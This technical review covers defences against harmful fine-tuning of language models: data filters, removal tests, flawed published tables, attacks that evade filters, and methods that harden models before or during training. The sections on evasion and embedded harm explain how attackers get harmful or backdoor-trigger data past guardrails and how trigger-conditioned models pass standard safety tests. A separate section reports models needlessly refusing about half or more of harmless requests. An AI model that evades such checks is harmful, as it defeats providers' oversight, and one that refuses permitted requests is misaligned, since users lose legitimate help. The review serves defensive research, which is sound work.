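Researchers test data filters with two kinds of experiment. In a ranking test, they fine-tune one copy of a model on only the examples the filter scores as riskiest and another on only the safest, then compare the attack success rates (ASRs). In a removal test, they delete the riskiest examples and fine-tune on the rest, as a provider would. The ranking test shows whether the scores are informative, but only the removal test measures how much protection the provider gets.

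In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on DataShield, their activation filter, using three models and two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Across these six settings, training on the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked riskiest gave attack success rates (ASRs) of 45.5% to 91.0% on DirectHarm4, while training on the safest 1,000 gave 0% to 10.2%. In the removal test, they dropped the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples and trained on the other 8,000, which gave ASRs of 14.25% to 60.0%.

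The removal test gives weaker results partly because the model still trains on the middle of the ranking. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with SQSD, for example, fine-tuning on only the second-riskiest fifth of Dolly produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 29.45%, and a filter that drops only the riskiest fifth would keep that data. The model also takes about eight times as many training steps on 8,000 examples as on 1,000.

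A ranking test can also exaggerate the danger of a dataset. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 63.75%, but fine-tuning on all 10,000 gave only 23.75%. Filtering the full dataset could therefore prevent little damage, even though the filter had found examples that were very harmful when used alone.

### DataShield's removal test

The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4 in each setting. Every filter removed 20% of the data.

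| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Two-sided gradient score | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 16.25% | 15.0% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 66.75% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
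| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% | 55.25% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

DataShield prevented 58% of the rise in ASR for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, but only 29% for Llama 3 on Dolly, where the model trained on filtered data still answered 60% of the harmful prompts. It prevented the largest share, 86%, for Llama 3 on Alpaca, but there the ASR rose by only 11 points without a filter. All three models kept more of their safety on Alpaca than on Dolly. Removing more of Dolly might have helped, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the 20% ratio.

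DataShield had a lower ASR than LARF in all six settings, and also on the two other safety tests, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. Its lead on DirectHarm4 was small in four settings, at 3.25 points or less. With 400 prompts and an ASR near 50%, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, and fine-tuning adds its own randomness. To show this variation, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots the lowest and highest harmfulness scores among five similarly fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues report only one figure per setting in the removal test, without a range. DataShield's consistent lead is some evidence that it is better than LARF, but its developers ran the comparison, and the size of the lead is uncertain.

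### Errors in the published tables

The removal test has no random-removal control, so GradSafe, the weakest filter overall, has to serve as a rough substitute. For Llama 3 on Alpaca, GradSafe lowered the attack success rate by 6 points and DataShield lowered it by 9.5, so a large part of DataShield's gain may have come from training on less data.

Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. In the DataShield paper's ranking tests, SEAL has the same ASR for the riskiest 1,000 examples as for the safest 1,000 in 16 of 18 comparisons. The same repetition appears in all 18 in the LARF preprint, and 34 of the 36 SEAL figures in the DataShield paper match the preprint's exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the preprint's figures instead of running SEAL again.

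The removal test gives another reason to doubt the ranking figures. For Llama 3.1 on Dolly, filtering with SEAL lowered the ASR from 80.5% to 53.75%. The ranking tests, however, put SEAL's ASR at 71.75% for both the riskiest and the safest examples, which would mean its scores were useless for this dataset. The ranking figures are therefore unreliable for SEAL, and Shen and colleagues' own comparison with random selection is better evidence.

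Two rows of the removal test are also duplicates:

- GradSafe's results for Llama 3 on Dolly are 74.25%, 81.5% and 67.59% on the three safety tests. Its results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are the same three numbers.
- The two-sided gradient score's results for Llama 3 on Dolly are 78.5%, 83.5% and 76.21%. These are also the results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly without a filter.

Two different models are very unlikely to match on all three tests by chance, so at least one row in each pair is probably wrong. The second pair matters more because, if the unfiltered Qwen2.5 row is the wrong one, the table cannot show how much any filter helped in that setting.

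Other problems are smaller. HarmBench figures should be multiples of 0.5% because the test has 200 prompts, but two of them, 44.40% and 56.20%, are not. In the ranking tests, each of the three models has the same HEx-PHI result for random examples on Alpaca as on Dolly. The LARF preprint gives the original Llama 3.1 an ASR of 3.50% on HarmBench and 5.86% on HEx-PHI, but the DataShield paper gives the same figures for the original Llama 3, so one of the papers has probably swapped the two models.

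None of these errors affects the main finding. The three Alpaca settings and the Llama 3.1 run on Dolly have no duplicated rows, and in all four, DataShield, LARF and SEAL lowered the ASR on every safety test. No filter brought the ASR back to its original level in any setting. LARF also did well in a comparison run by a competing group. The precise differences between filters and the results for GradSafe and the gradient score on Dolly are less trustworthy. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, acknowledge that filtering alone cannot fully prevent safety erosion.

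### LARF on code, medical and maths data

Zhang and colleagues report no task scores for the filtered models. Li and colleagues do, for models that they fine-tuned on three specialised datasets. They took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed 2,000 with each filter, and measured task performance as follows:

- For Magicoder, a programming dataset, they used HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.
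- For PubMedQA, they used its own test questions about medical research.
- For MetaMath, they used the MATH benchmark.

The filters were compared with random removal, and the results were averaged over three runs. The table shows the task score after each kind of removal, and how the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 changed when the examples to remove were chosen with LARF instead of at random.

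| Data and model | Task score, random removal | Task score, LARF | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 3 | 53.05% | 53.05% | −6.0 points |
| Code, Llama 3.1 | 62.50% | 62.80% | −4.25 points |
| Code, Qwen2.5 | 71.95% | 72.56% | −6.0 points |
| Medicine, Llama 3 | 76.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 points |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 | 76.5% | 76.8% | −0.75 points |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% | −5.25 points |
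| Maths, Llama 3 | 21.22% | 21.34% | −0.75 points |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 | 28.36% | 29.02% | 0 points |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 | 36.77% | 36.74% | −0.75 points |

LARF's task scores were all within 0.7 points of those for random removal, and its largest difference on HumanEval was one problem. Li and colleagues write that all the filters stayed within 1% of random removal, but HumanEval results for the two-sided gradient score differed from random removal's by up to 1.8 points, in both directions.

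The safety gains were also small, except on code and for Qwen2.5 on medical data. In the other five settings, LARF lowered the ASR by less than one point, if at all. For Llama 3.1 on medical data, SEAL and the gradient score gave ASRs of 18.0% and 20.5%, worse than the 11.0% from random removal. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained only two of the seven kinds of weight matrix in this experiment, while Zhang and colleagues trained all seven. The milder training may have left less damage for a filter to prevent.

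The ASR also misses some of the harm, because it counts only the responses that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5. With random removal, Llama 3 had an ASR of 28.0% after training on code and 29.25% after training on medical data, but its average rating was 2.23 after code and 3.23 after medicine. Excluding the 5s, responses averaged about 1.2 after code and 2.5 after medicine, so the medical model gave many more partly harmful answers. On medical data, LARF lowered the average rating only from 3.23 to 3.21 for Llama 3, but from 3.22 to 2.71 for Qwen2.5.

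Li and colleagues included a control that Zhang and colleagues left out, and found that LARF reduced performance no more than deleting the same number of examples at random. Their experiment has no run on all 10,000 examples, so it does not show how much deleting 2,000 of them reduces performance, or how much safety erosion there was to prevent. The results also cannot fill the gaps in the DataShield tables, because the data, the judge and the training settings all differ.

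Task scores for the models before fine-tuning are also missing. If Llama 3 could already solve about 53% of HumanEval, an unchanged score would be little indication of whether it had learned anything from the programming data. A better measure is the share of the improvement that remains after filtering. In He and colleagues' maths results, training on the 100 lowest-scoring GSM8K problems raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for random problems, so the safer selection lost about 70% of the improvement.

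### How filtering can lower task performance

The simplest way filtering can hurt task performance is by leaving fewer examples to learn from. Comparing training on the full dataset with training after random removal measures this effect directly. When Reddy and colleagues made this comparison while building SafeTulu, removing a random 20% of Tulu 3 changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any of four models. Tulu 3 has almost a million examples, so plenty of maths examples remain after a fifth of the data is removed.

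A filter might also remove especially useful examples. LARF and DataShield tend to remove long answers, and SimpleLoRIF tends to remove direct ones, such as answers to simple programming tasks. The clearest measured loss is in the same SafeTulu experiments, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 23.5% on GSM8K after filtering with the two-sided gradient score, compared with 33.4% without a filter and 31.9% after random removal. The filter and the random control removed the same number of examples, so the loss must come from which examples the filter removed, or from chance. The standard error over three runs was 4.9 points, so one bad run could account for much of the drop. The other three models lost less than a point or improved.

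Standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, PubMedQA and MATH check whether a final answer or program is correct. If a filter removed the most thorough explanations from the fine-tuning data, the model might explain its answers less well and still get the same score. Zhang and colleagues describe designing data that is both safe and useful as a critical challenge, especially for tasks that need lengthy reasoning.

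Filtering also changes the mix of topics. SimpleLoRIF removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, but 7.9% of one maths collection, 17.3% of a programming collection and 31.9% of No Robots, a collection of instructions and answers written by people. The effect could be stronger in a customer's dataset. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are brainstorming requests and the rest are short classification tasks. If a filter removes 1,500 of the brainstorming examples and 500 of the others, brainstorming falls from 20% of the data to about 6%. Scores on a test made up mostly of classification tasks would hardly change, but users who want brainstorming might notice the difference. This is a realistic concern because DataShield ranks brainstorming among the riskiest kinds of example in Dolly. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues break task performance down by type of request.

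Weighting tokens instead of removing examples can avoid some of these losses, but as the DR-SFT results showed, it has costs of its own.

### Small datasets

Losing examples should matter more when the dataset is small. Many of the datasets in these experiments have 10,000 examples or more, but a company might have only a few hundred or a few thousand.

Ham and colleagues varied the number of user examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GSM8K problems mixed with harmful exchanges. The table shows results for ordinary fine-tuning without a filter.

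| User examples | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 39.9% |
| 1,500 | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| 2,000 | 55.7% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 63.2% | 46.4% |

Accuracy rose by 6.9 points between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, or roughly 0.7 points per 100 examples, and stopped rising beyond 2,000. Dropping 20% of a 1,500-example dataset would therefore lower accuracy by about two points, while dropping 20% of a 2,500-example dataset would have no measurable effect. These are estimates, because Ham and colleagues varied the size of the dataset rather than filtering a fixed one. The harmful examples may also have affected the maths scores.

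In the same table, the share of harmful answers was about four times as high with 2,500 examples as with 1,000, probably because the model saw more harmful examples and took more training steps. Filtering may therefore matter less for a small dataset.

Ham and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 examples, described earlier, give mixed evidence on whether filtering harms task performance. Maths accuracy rose with their Llama Guard filter but fell slightly with Ref-Teacher's filter when they used it without the soft targets. Both filters removed mostly harmful examples, which don't help with maths. A filter aimed at harmless-looking examples would remove useful data, so it could reduce accuracy more. The LARF and DataShield experiments did not test this on such a small dataset, as both removed examples from sets of 10,000.

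### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing almost everything, so researchers also measure how often it refuses prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. XSTest has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses it to evaluate safety training, and has GPT-4o label each response because a search for refusal phrases could miss a polite explanation that declines the request. A model trained on one fixed refusal sentence refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones.

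Neither the DataShield nor the LARF tables include such a test. The omission matters most for the ranking tests, where models trained on the safest examples often had lower ASRs than the original models. Training may have made them better at recognising harmful requests, but it may also have made them more likely to refuse in general or to give answers too short to be harmful.

Reddy and colleagues did measure needless refusals, using ORBench, a larger test of the same kind. These are the shares of harmless requests that each model refused:

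| Model | No filter | Random removal | LLM judge | Two-sided gradient score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.3% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.9% | 61.6% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 49.5% | 47.7% | 57.3% | 47.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 63.8% | 73.5% | 71.7% | 66.5% |

SimpleLoRIF changed the refusal rate by less than four points in every model. Filtering examples by content with the judge raised the rate by 7.8 points for Olmo and 4.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge may have removed helpful answers on sensitive subjects, since its scoring instructions also covered mild cases such as financial advice without disclaimers. Small differences in this table mean little, though, because the standard errors reach 5.8 points and random removal alone lowered the rate for Llama-3.2-1B by 9.3 points.

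Even without a filter, all these models refused about half or more of the harmless requests. Further damage may therefore be harder to see on this test than on one where the unfiltered model refuses almost none.

Research on safety training suggests that filtering could increase needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these refusals to cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing. Models still refused many harmless requests after safety training that included about 22,000 general Alpaca examples. In the paper's Llama-2 results, adding 248 harmless examples that matched the cues led to far fewer needless refusals. Filters that remove examples similar to harmful references may also remove harmless examples of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Testing the model on harmless requests before and after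 filtering would show whether needless refusals increase.

### Filtering compared with a lower learning rate

The trade-off between safety and task performance also depends on the learning rate. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the DataShield paper, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. On most tasks, the higher rate gave better accuracy but eroded safety much more. *DataRx* suggests that users who choose a high rate for its accuracy may weaken their model's safety without realising it.

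A provider could therefore improve safety without filtering, by lowering the learning rate and accepting some loss of accuracy. Filtering is worthwhile only if it gives a lower ASR at the same accuracy than lowering the learning rate does. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning on both the full and filtered datasets at several learning rates and plotting accuracy against ASR for every run. The removal tests of DataShield and LARF each use a single learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁴, so they cannot show whether it does.

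## Filters against people who try to evade them

The last section covered filters tested on data that nobody had designed to evade them. Good results on such data do not show that a filter is secure, because an attacker chooses examples to get past it.

A filter's error rates therefore mean less against an attacker. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that let through 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. If a careless customer uploaded 1,000 harmful examples, about 77 would probably get through. But the 7.71% is an average over one test set, and an attacker can choose different examples, for which the rate could be far higher. Huang and colleagues also report that published attacks have got harmful training data past moderation classifiers, though data that got past one classifier did not always get past another.

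The attacker usually also wants the model to keep doing its stated task. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) counts this as part of a successful attack, because normal task accuracy hides the loss of safety.

### What each kind of filter assumes

Each kind of filter looks for harm in a particular place, so an attacker can try to make sure the harm is somewhere else.

| Defence | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
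|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | The harm is visible in the text | Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals |
| Gradient score | One training step from the scoring model reveals the harm | Effects that appear only later in training |
| Activation score | Harmful examples lie in a direction that the references capture | Kinds of harm that the references do not cover |
| SEAL | Harmful examples are hard to learn alongside the safe data | Harmful examples that fit the safe data easily |
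| DR-SFT (token weights) | A safety-degraded model finds harmful tokens much likelier than a safe one does | Kinds of harm that the degraded model has not learned |

Most of these methods also judge examples one at a time. That fails when the harm is spread over many examples, because a cut-off for each example does not limit their total effect. Suppose a filter removes every example with a gradient score above 0.2. It would remove ten openly harmful examples that score 1.0 each, but keep a hundred examples that score 0.1 each. Both sets have a total score of 10, so by the one-step approximation they make harmful answers more likely by the same amount.

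The effects of individual examples don't simply add up in real training, but small effects do seem to accumulate. Guo and colleagues saw this even without an attacker, as fine-tuning on just the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples made a model much less safe. To catch this kind of harm, a provider would have to assess the dataset as a whole or test the finished model.

Judging whole examples also works badly when harmful content is embedded in useful content, because a single score mixes the two. Most defence papers avoid this case by assuming that each example is either harmful or harmless, an assumption Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly.

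### Harmful content inside harmless examples

An and colleagues, who developed DR-SFT, tested this case in June 2026 with two guardrail models, Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and ShieldGemma-9B. They gave each model harmful examples from two datasets, first on their own and then inside harmless maths questions. In both datasets, the guardrails blocked far fewer of the examples placed inside maths questions. They chart the block rates and call the fall substantial in the text, but don't give a number there.

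An and colleagues conclude that filtering whole examples is too coarse, and that providers also need defences that work during fine-tuning. They present their experiment as a stress test and do not claim "universal detector evasion". The experiment covers only two guardrails, both of which check each example as a whole. A guardrail that checked an example piece by piece might do better, as STAR-DSS does when it scores partial responses. They did not try any gradient or activation filters on this data.

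The enclosed content still weakened the model's safety when it made up a small part of the dataset. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on maths data in which 5% or 1% of the examples contained harmful content.

| Share of examples with harmful content | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | 36.4% | 29.6% |
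| 1% | 31.8% | 27.2% | 16.3% |

Some of this may be accidental erosion of safety, since fine-tuning the same model on harmless dialogue summaries gave an attack success rate of 20.5%. The experiment did not include a run on the maths data alone.

Weighting tokens does not solve the problem either. When the harmful content was in dialogue summaries instead of maths problems, DR-SFT lowered the attack success rate from 77.2% to 48.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 83.3% to 40.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 90.0% to 75.4% for Gemma-3-4B-IT. DR-SFT was designed for this kind of data, and An and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

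### A filter tested against an informed attacker

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, did run such a test on a gradient-based filter. GradSentry looks for examples that plant a backdoor, the kind of trigger-activated behaviour described earlier. It computes each example's gradient for the model's final layer, which turns activations into word probabilities, and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. If σ₁ to σ_k are the k largest singular values of the gradient matrix (the sizes of its main components), the score is

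$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}.$$

The score is 0 when one component accounts for everything and 1 when all are equal. With four components, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 0.12. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. They attribute this to the model having to learn both the ordinary task and the trigger from a poisoned example, which spreads the gradient out. The filter sets its threshold at the lowest point between the two groups of scores.

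Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knew its score, its threshold rule and the layer it examines, and who altered the poisoned examples to make their gradients look more like those of clean ones. They tried two strengths of this attack on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without the filter, the attack worked on 65.85% to 99.95% of prompts containing the trigger. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all eight tests and reduced the success rate to 0%.

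The filter removed few clean examples from three of the datasets. On the fourth, WebQA, the reported accuracy figures imply that it removed about three clean examples for every four poisoned ones. It also removed 10.6% of a version of WebQA with no poisoned examples, so honest customers would lose some of their data.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The attacker had to keep the same trigger and the same target output, a single fixed phrase, which probably gave the filter a consistent signal. Someone who wants a model to answer harmful requests in general can choose from many more kinds of examples. The filter's developers also designed the attack by hand, and an automated search might find examples with low scores.

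Activation filters, and gradient filters aimed at general safety erosion, might be robust to evasion, but there seems to be no published test of this kind for them. According to Huang and colleagues, SEAL and SAFT were tested only on plain harmful data. *GradShield* explicitly excludes backdoors and attacks that use coded text. Its score measures how training shifts the model between opening with "I" and opening with "Sure", and in one check the score's signal survived when the harmful answers opened with other words. But the developers chose that one variation themselves, and the attacker in the check was not trying to lower the score.

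### What a fair test needs

A fair test would measure the worst result that a capable attacker can achieve within stated limits. It needs at least the following:

1. **An attacker who knows the method.** The attacker should know the score and the rule for setting the cut-off. A harder version would also reveal the scoring model and the reference examples, to show how much the filter depends on keeping them secret.
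2. **A limited number of examples and attempts.** If each upload has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, and the chances are independent, ten uploads give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A result for a single upload would make the filter look much safer than it is.
3. **A check that the data still causes harm.** Changes that help an example pass may also make it harmless. The tester should fine-tune on the same data without the filter and measure the ASR, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model stays safe even then, getting past the filter achieved nothing.
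4. **Several reference sets.** An attacker may succeed against one set and fail against another. Huang and colleagues add that the defender's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's, because a defence against data that the defender already has proves little.

The test should also include prompts with possible triggers. It should measure performance on the customer's task too, because a filter that removes most of the data would be hard to evade but of little use.

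*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a way to harden models before fine-tuning and tests it against attackers who adapt the training settings, the loss function or the order of harmful and harmless data. Tests of a filter should instead vary the examples, because the customer controls those.

### What a filter still does for a provider

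A filter can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker, because many people who upload harmful data won't try to hide it or won't know it is there. *GradShield* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples that erode safety. The table shows the ASR with openly harmful examples and with the identity-shifting examples described earlier.

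| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Identity-shifting examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Qi and colleagues published the identity-shifting examples in 2023, before GradShield existed. The right-hand column therefore shows that a gradient filter can catch harmful examples that a text classifier misses, but it does not show how the filter would perform against data designed to evade it.

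Filtering also makes attacks take more money and effort. *GradShield* argues that an attacker who submits heavily poisoned data would have to pay for repeated fine-tuning. The money may not matter much, since Qi and colleagues' smallest attack cost almost nothing. The effort could matter more, because the attacker has to find data that both passes the filter and does damage. Huang and colleagues consider attacks with harmless data weaker than those with harmful data. If so, a filter at least forces attackers to use a weaker method. But in experiments by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, carefully selected harmless examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones.

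A provider can also test the fine-tuned model for safety before releasing it, which catches some failures however the data got through. *GradShield* builds this into its procedure:

1. Fine-tune on the whole dataset and run the safety test. If the model passes, release it without any filtering.
2. If it fails, score the examples, remove the worst ones and fine-tune the original model again.
3. Repeat the safety and task tests, adjusting the cut-off each time.
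4. Reject the customer's request if no version passes within a set number of rounds.

The test mattered most for heavily poisoned datasets. When 70% of the examples were harmful, the ASR was 45% after one round of filtering and 0% after two. When 90% were harmful, the ASR was still 95% after one round, so a provider that filtered once and skipped the test would have released a model that answered almost every harmful request. A second round lowered the ASR to 25%.

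Safety tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. An and colleagues trained models to refuse plain harmful requests but answer them when the prompt also contained a task like the customer's. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% on plain requests and 85.5% on requests that came with such a task. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, the figures were below 0.1% and 91.2%. With DR-SFT, the ASR on requests with such a task was still 26.3% for Llama and 19.6% for Gemma.

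Those models would have passed a standard safety test. The provider could probably have caught them by adding harmful requests to prompts from the customer's own dataset, because the trigger was ordinary task content. This method would not catch a model whose trigger the provider has no reason to try.

A provider that hosts the model can also run a moderation classifier on its prompts and answers while customers use it. The classifier checks the actual answers, so the provider does not need to guess which trigger produces harmful ones. The classifier can still miss harmful answers in coded text or in categories it does not cover.

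## Filtering compared with hardening the model beforehand and repairing it afterwards

Filtering changes the data that a model trains on, while other defences leave the data as it is and change the model. Some harden the model during safety training, before any customer uploads a dataset. Others alter the fine-tuning run or repair the model afterwards.

### Hardening the model during safety training

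Three methods from 2024 began this line of work. As Nguyen and colleagues describe them, Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that refusals survive later shifts, and RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. Booster simulates an attack. It measures how much one harmful training step of length ρ would lower the loss on known harmful examples, and adds that drop to the safety-training loss as a penalty:

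$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\rVert}\Big)\Big].$$

Under the linear approximation behind the gradient scores, the bracket is about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient. The penalty therefore shortens that gradient, so harmful examples in a customer's dataset move the model less when fine-tuning starts.

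Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, uses the same penalty but recalculates λ at every step, and drops the penalty when safety training is already reducing it. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During the customer's fine-tuning, it then weights the examples in each batch by comparing the dataset's answer y with a stock refusal y_r:

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

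A safety-trained model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2, their weights would be 0.98 and 0.02.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-2-7B, as judged by a moderation model, after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples with different contamination rates. Lisa alternates between training on safe data and on the user's data.

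| Defence | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 11.3% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 7.2% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 23.6% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Lisa | 1.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Antibody | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 15.1% |

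Booster's protection weakened as the contamination rate rose. The provider fixes this kind of defence before seeing any customer's data, so the defence can't adapt to many harmful examples, a long run or a high learning rate. Antibody's protection weakened less because part of the method works during fine-tuning. At 20% contamination, the new safety-training penalty alone lowered the ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%, the example weights took it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training to 1.2%. But Antibody's ASR rose noticeably at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the rate that the DataShield and LARF removal tests used.

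Defending the model was harder when the harmless part of the dataset was general instruction data. In a single run with AlpacaEval, Antibody's attack success rate was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa and 39.5% without a defence. Antibody's weights may explain some of this, because they depend on how much likelier the dataset's answer is than a refusal. A harmless-looking example that makes the model more compliant would therefore keep a high weight.

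Antibody's safety training took 5.81 hours, compared with 1.00 for ordinary safety training, but the provider does it only once. Each customer's fine-tuning run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

The choice of safety-training data matters as well. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, select it with a bilevel method related to SEAL's. The outer problem looks for example weights w that keep the loss f on held-out safety data low even after a step in the harmful direction:

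$$\min_w f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big).$$

Here θ*(w) is the model trained on the weighted safety data, h is the loss on harmful examples and α is the size of the simulated step. With 5,000 selected examples, the ASR after an attack was 61%, compared with 65% for 5,000 random ones. The larger benefit was speed. Training on the selected data was 2.46 times as fast as training on the full dataset and produced a model that was about as safe. Using the selected data also cut the training time of RepNoise and of a memory-saving version of Vaccine by about 57%. But a model that gives harmful answers to 61% of harmful requests still needs another defence.

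### Correcting the updates during fine-tuning

The simplest defence at this stage is SafeInstr, which mixes a few safety examples into the customer's data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that it works when a small share of the customer's examples are harmful but fails when the share is large. They trace the failure to conflicting gradients. On clean data, the gradients of the customer's task and the safety data were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and to −0.16 when all were.

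SafeGrad computes both gradients at every step. If their dot product is negative, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety before adding the two:

$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}},\qquad g=g'_{\text{task}}+g_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the task gradient is (3, −4) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), their sum is (3, −2), and a training step along it raises the safety loss. SafeGrad first changes the task gradient to (3, 0), so the sum is (3, 2) and a step along it lowers the safety loss. The step is unchanged in the first coordinate, which stands for the user's task.

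The safety gradient comes from a loss that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, much like Ref-Teacher's soft targets. With only ten safety examples, this loss gave an ASR of 4.6%, against 31.5% for ordinary training on the refusals. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 film-review examples and judged the answers with Llama Guard:

| Defence | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy |
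|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad's attack success rate hardly changed with the contamination rate. But the near-zero similarity on clean data suggests that the projection has little to remove when ordinary data erodes safety, so most of the protection would then have to come from the added safety gradient. The experiments do not test this well, because none of their three tasks (film reviews, news topics and maths) uses a general instruction dataset.

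Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, let the user's update go ahead and then correct it. After each task step, which gives parameters θ⁺, they check the loss on a safe example. If it is above a threshold τ, they take a step back towards safety:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^+-\alpha\,g_{\text{safe}},\qquad \alpha=\min\!\Big(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+)-\tau}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2},\ \eta\Big).$$

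The fraction is the smallest step that would bring the safe loss down to τ if the loss were linear, and η is the ordinary learning rate, which caps the step. If the safe loss is 0.5, τ is 0.2 and the squared gradient length is 1,000, the full correction would be 0.0003, but the paper's learning rate of 0.00005 limits it to a sixth of that. Whenever the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on a safe example. Removing the cap lowered the average ASR from 9.5% to 5.0%, but it also lowered maths accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

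SPARD also chooses which safe examples to use, up to 3% of the size of the user's dataset. It favours examples that resemble the user's data and differ from each other. For a pair with relevance scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s to each other, the selection score is

$$(q_1q_2)^{8}\,(1-s^2).$$

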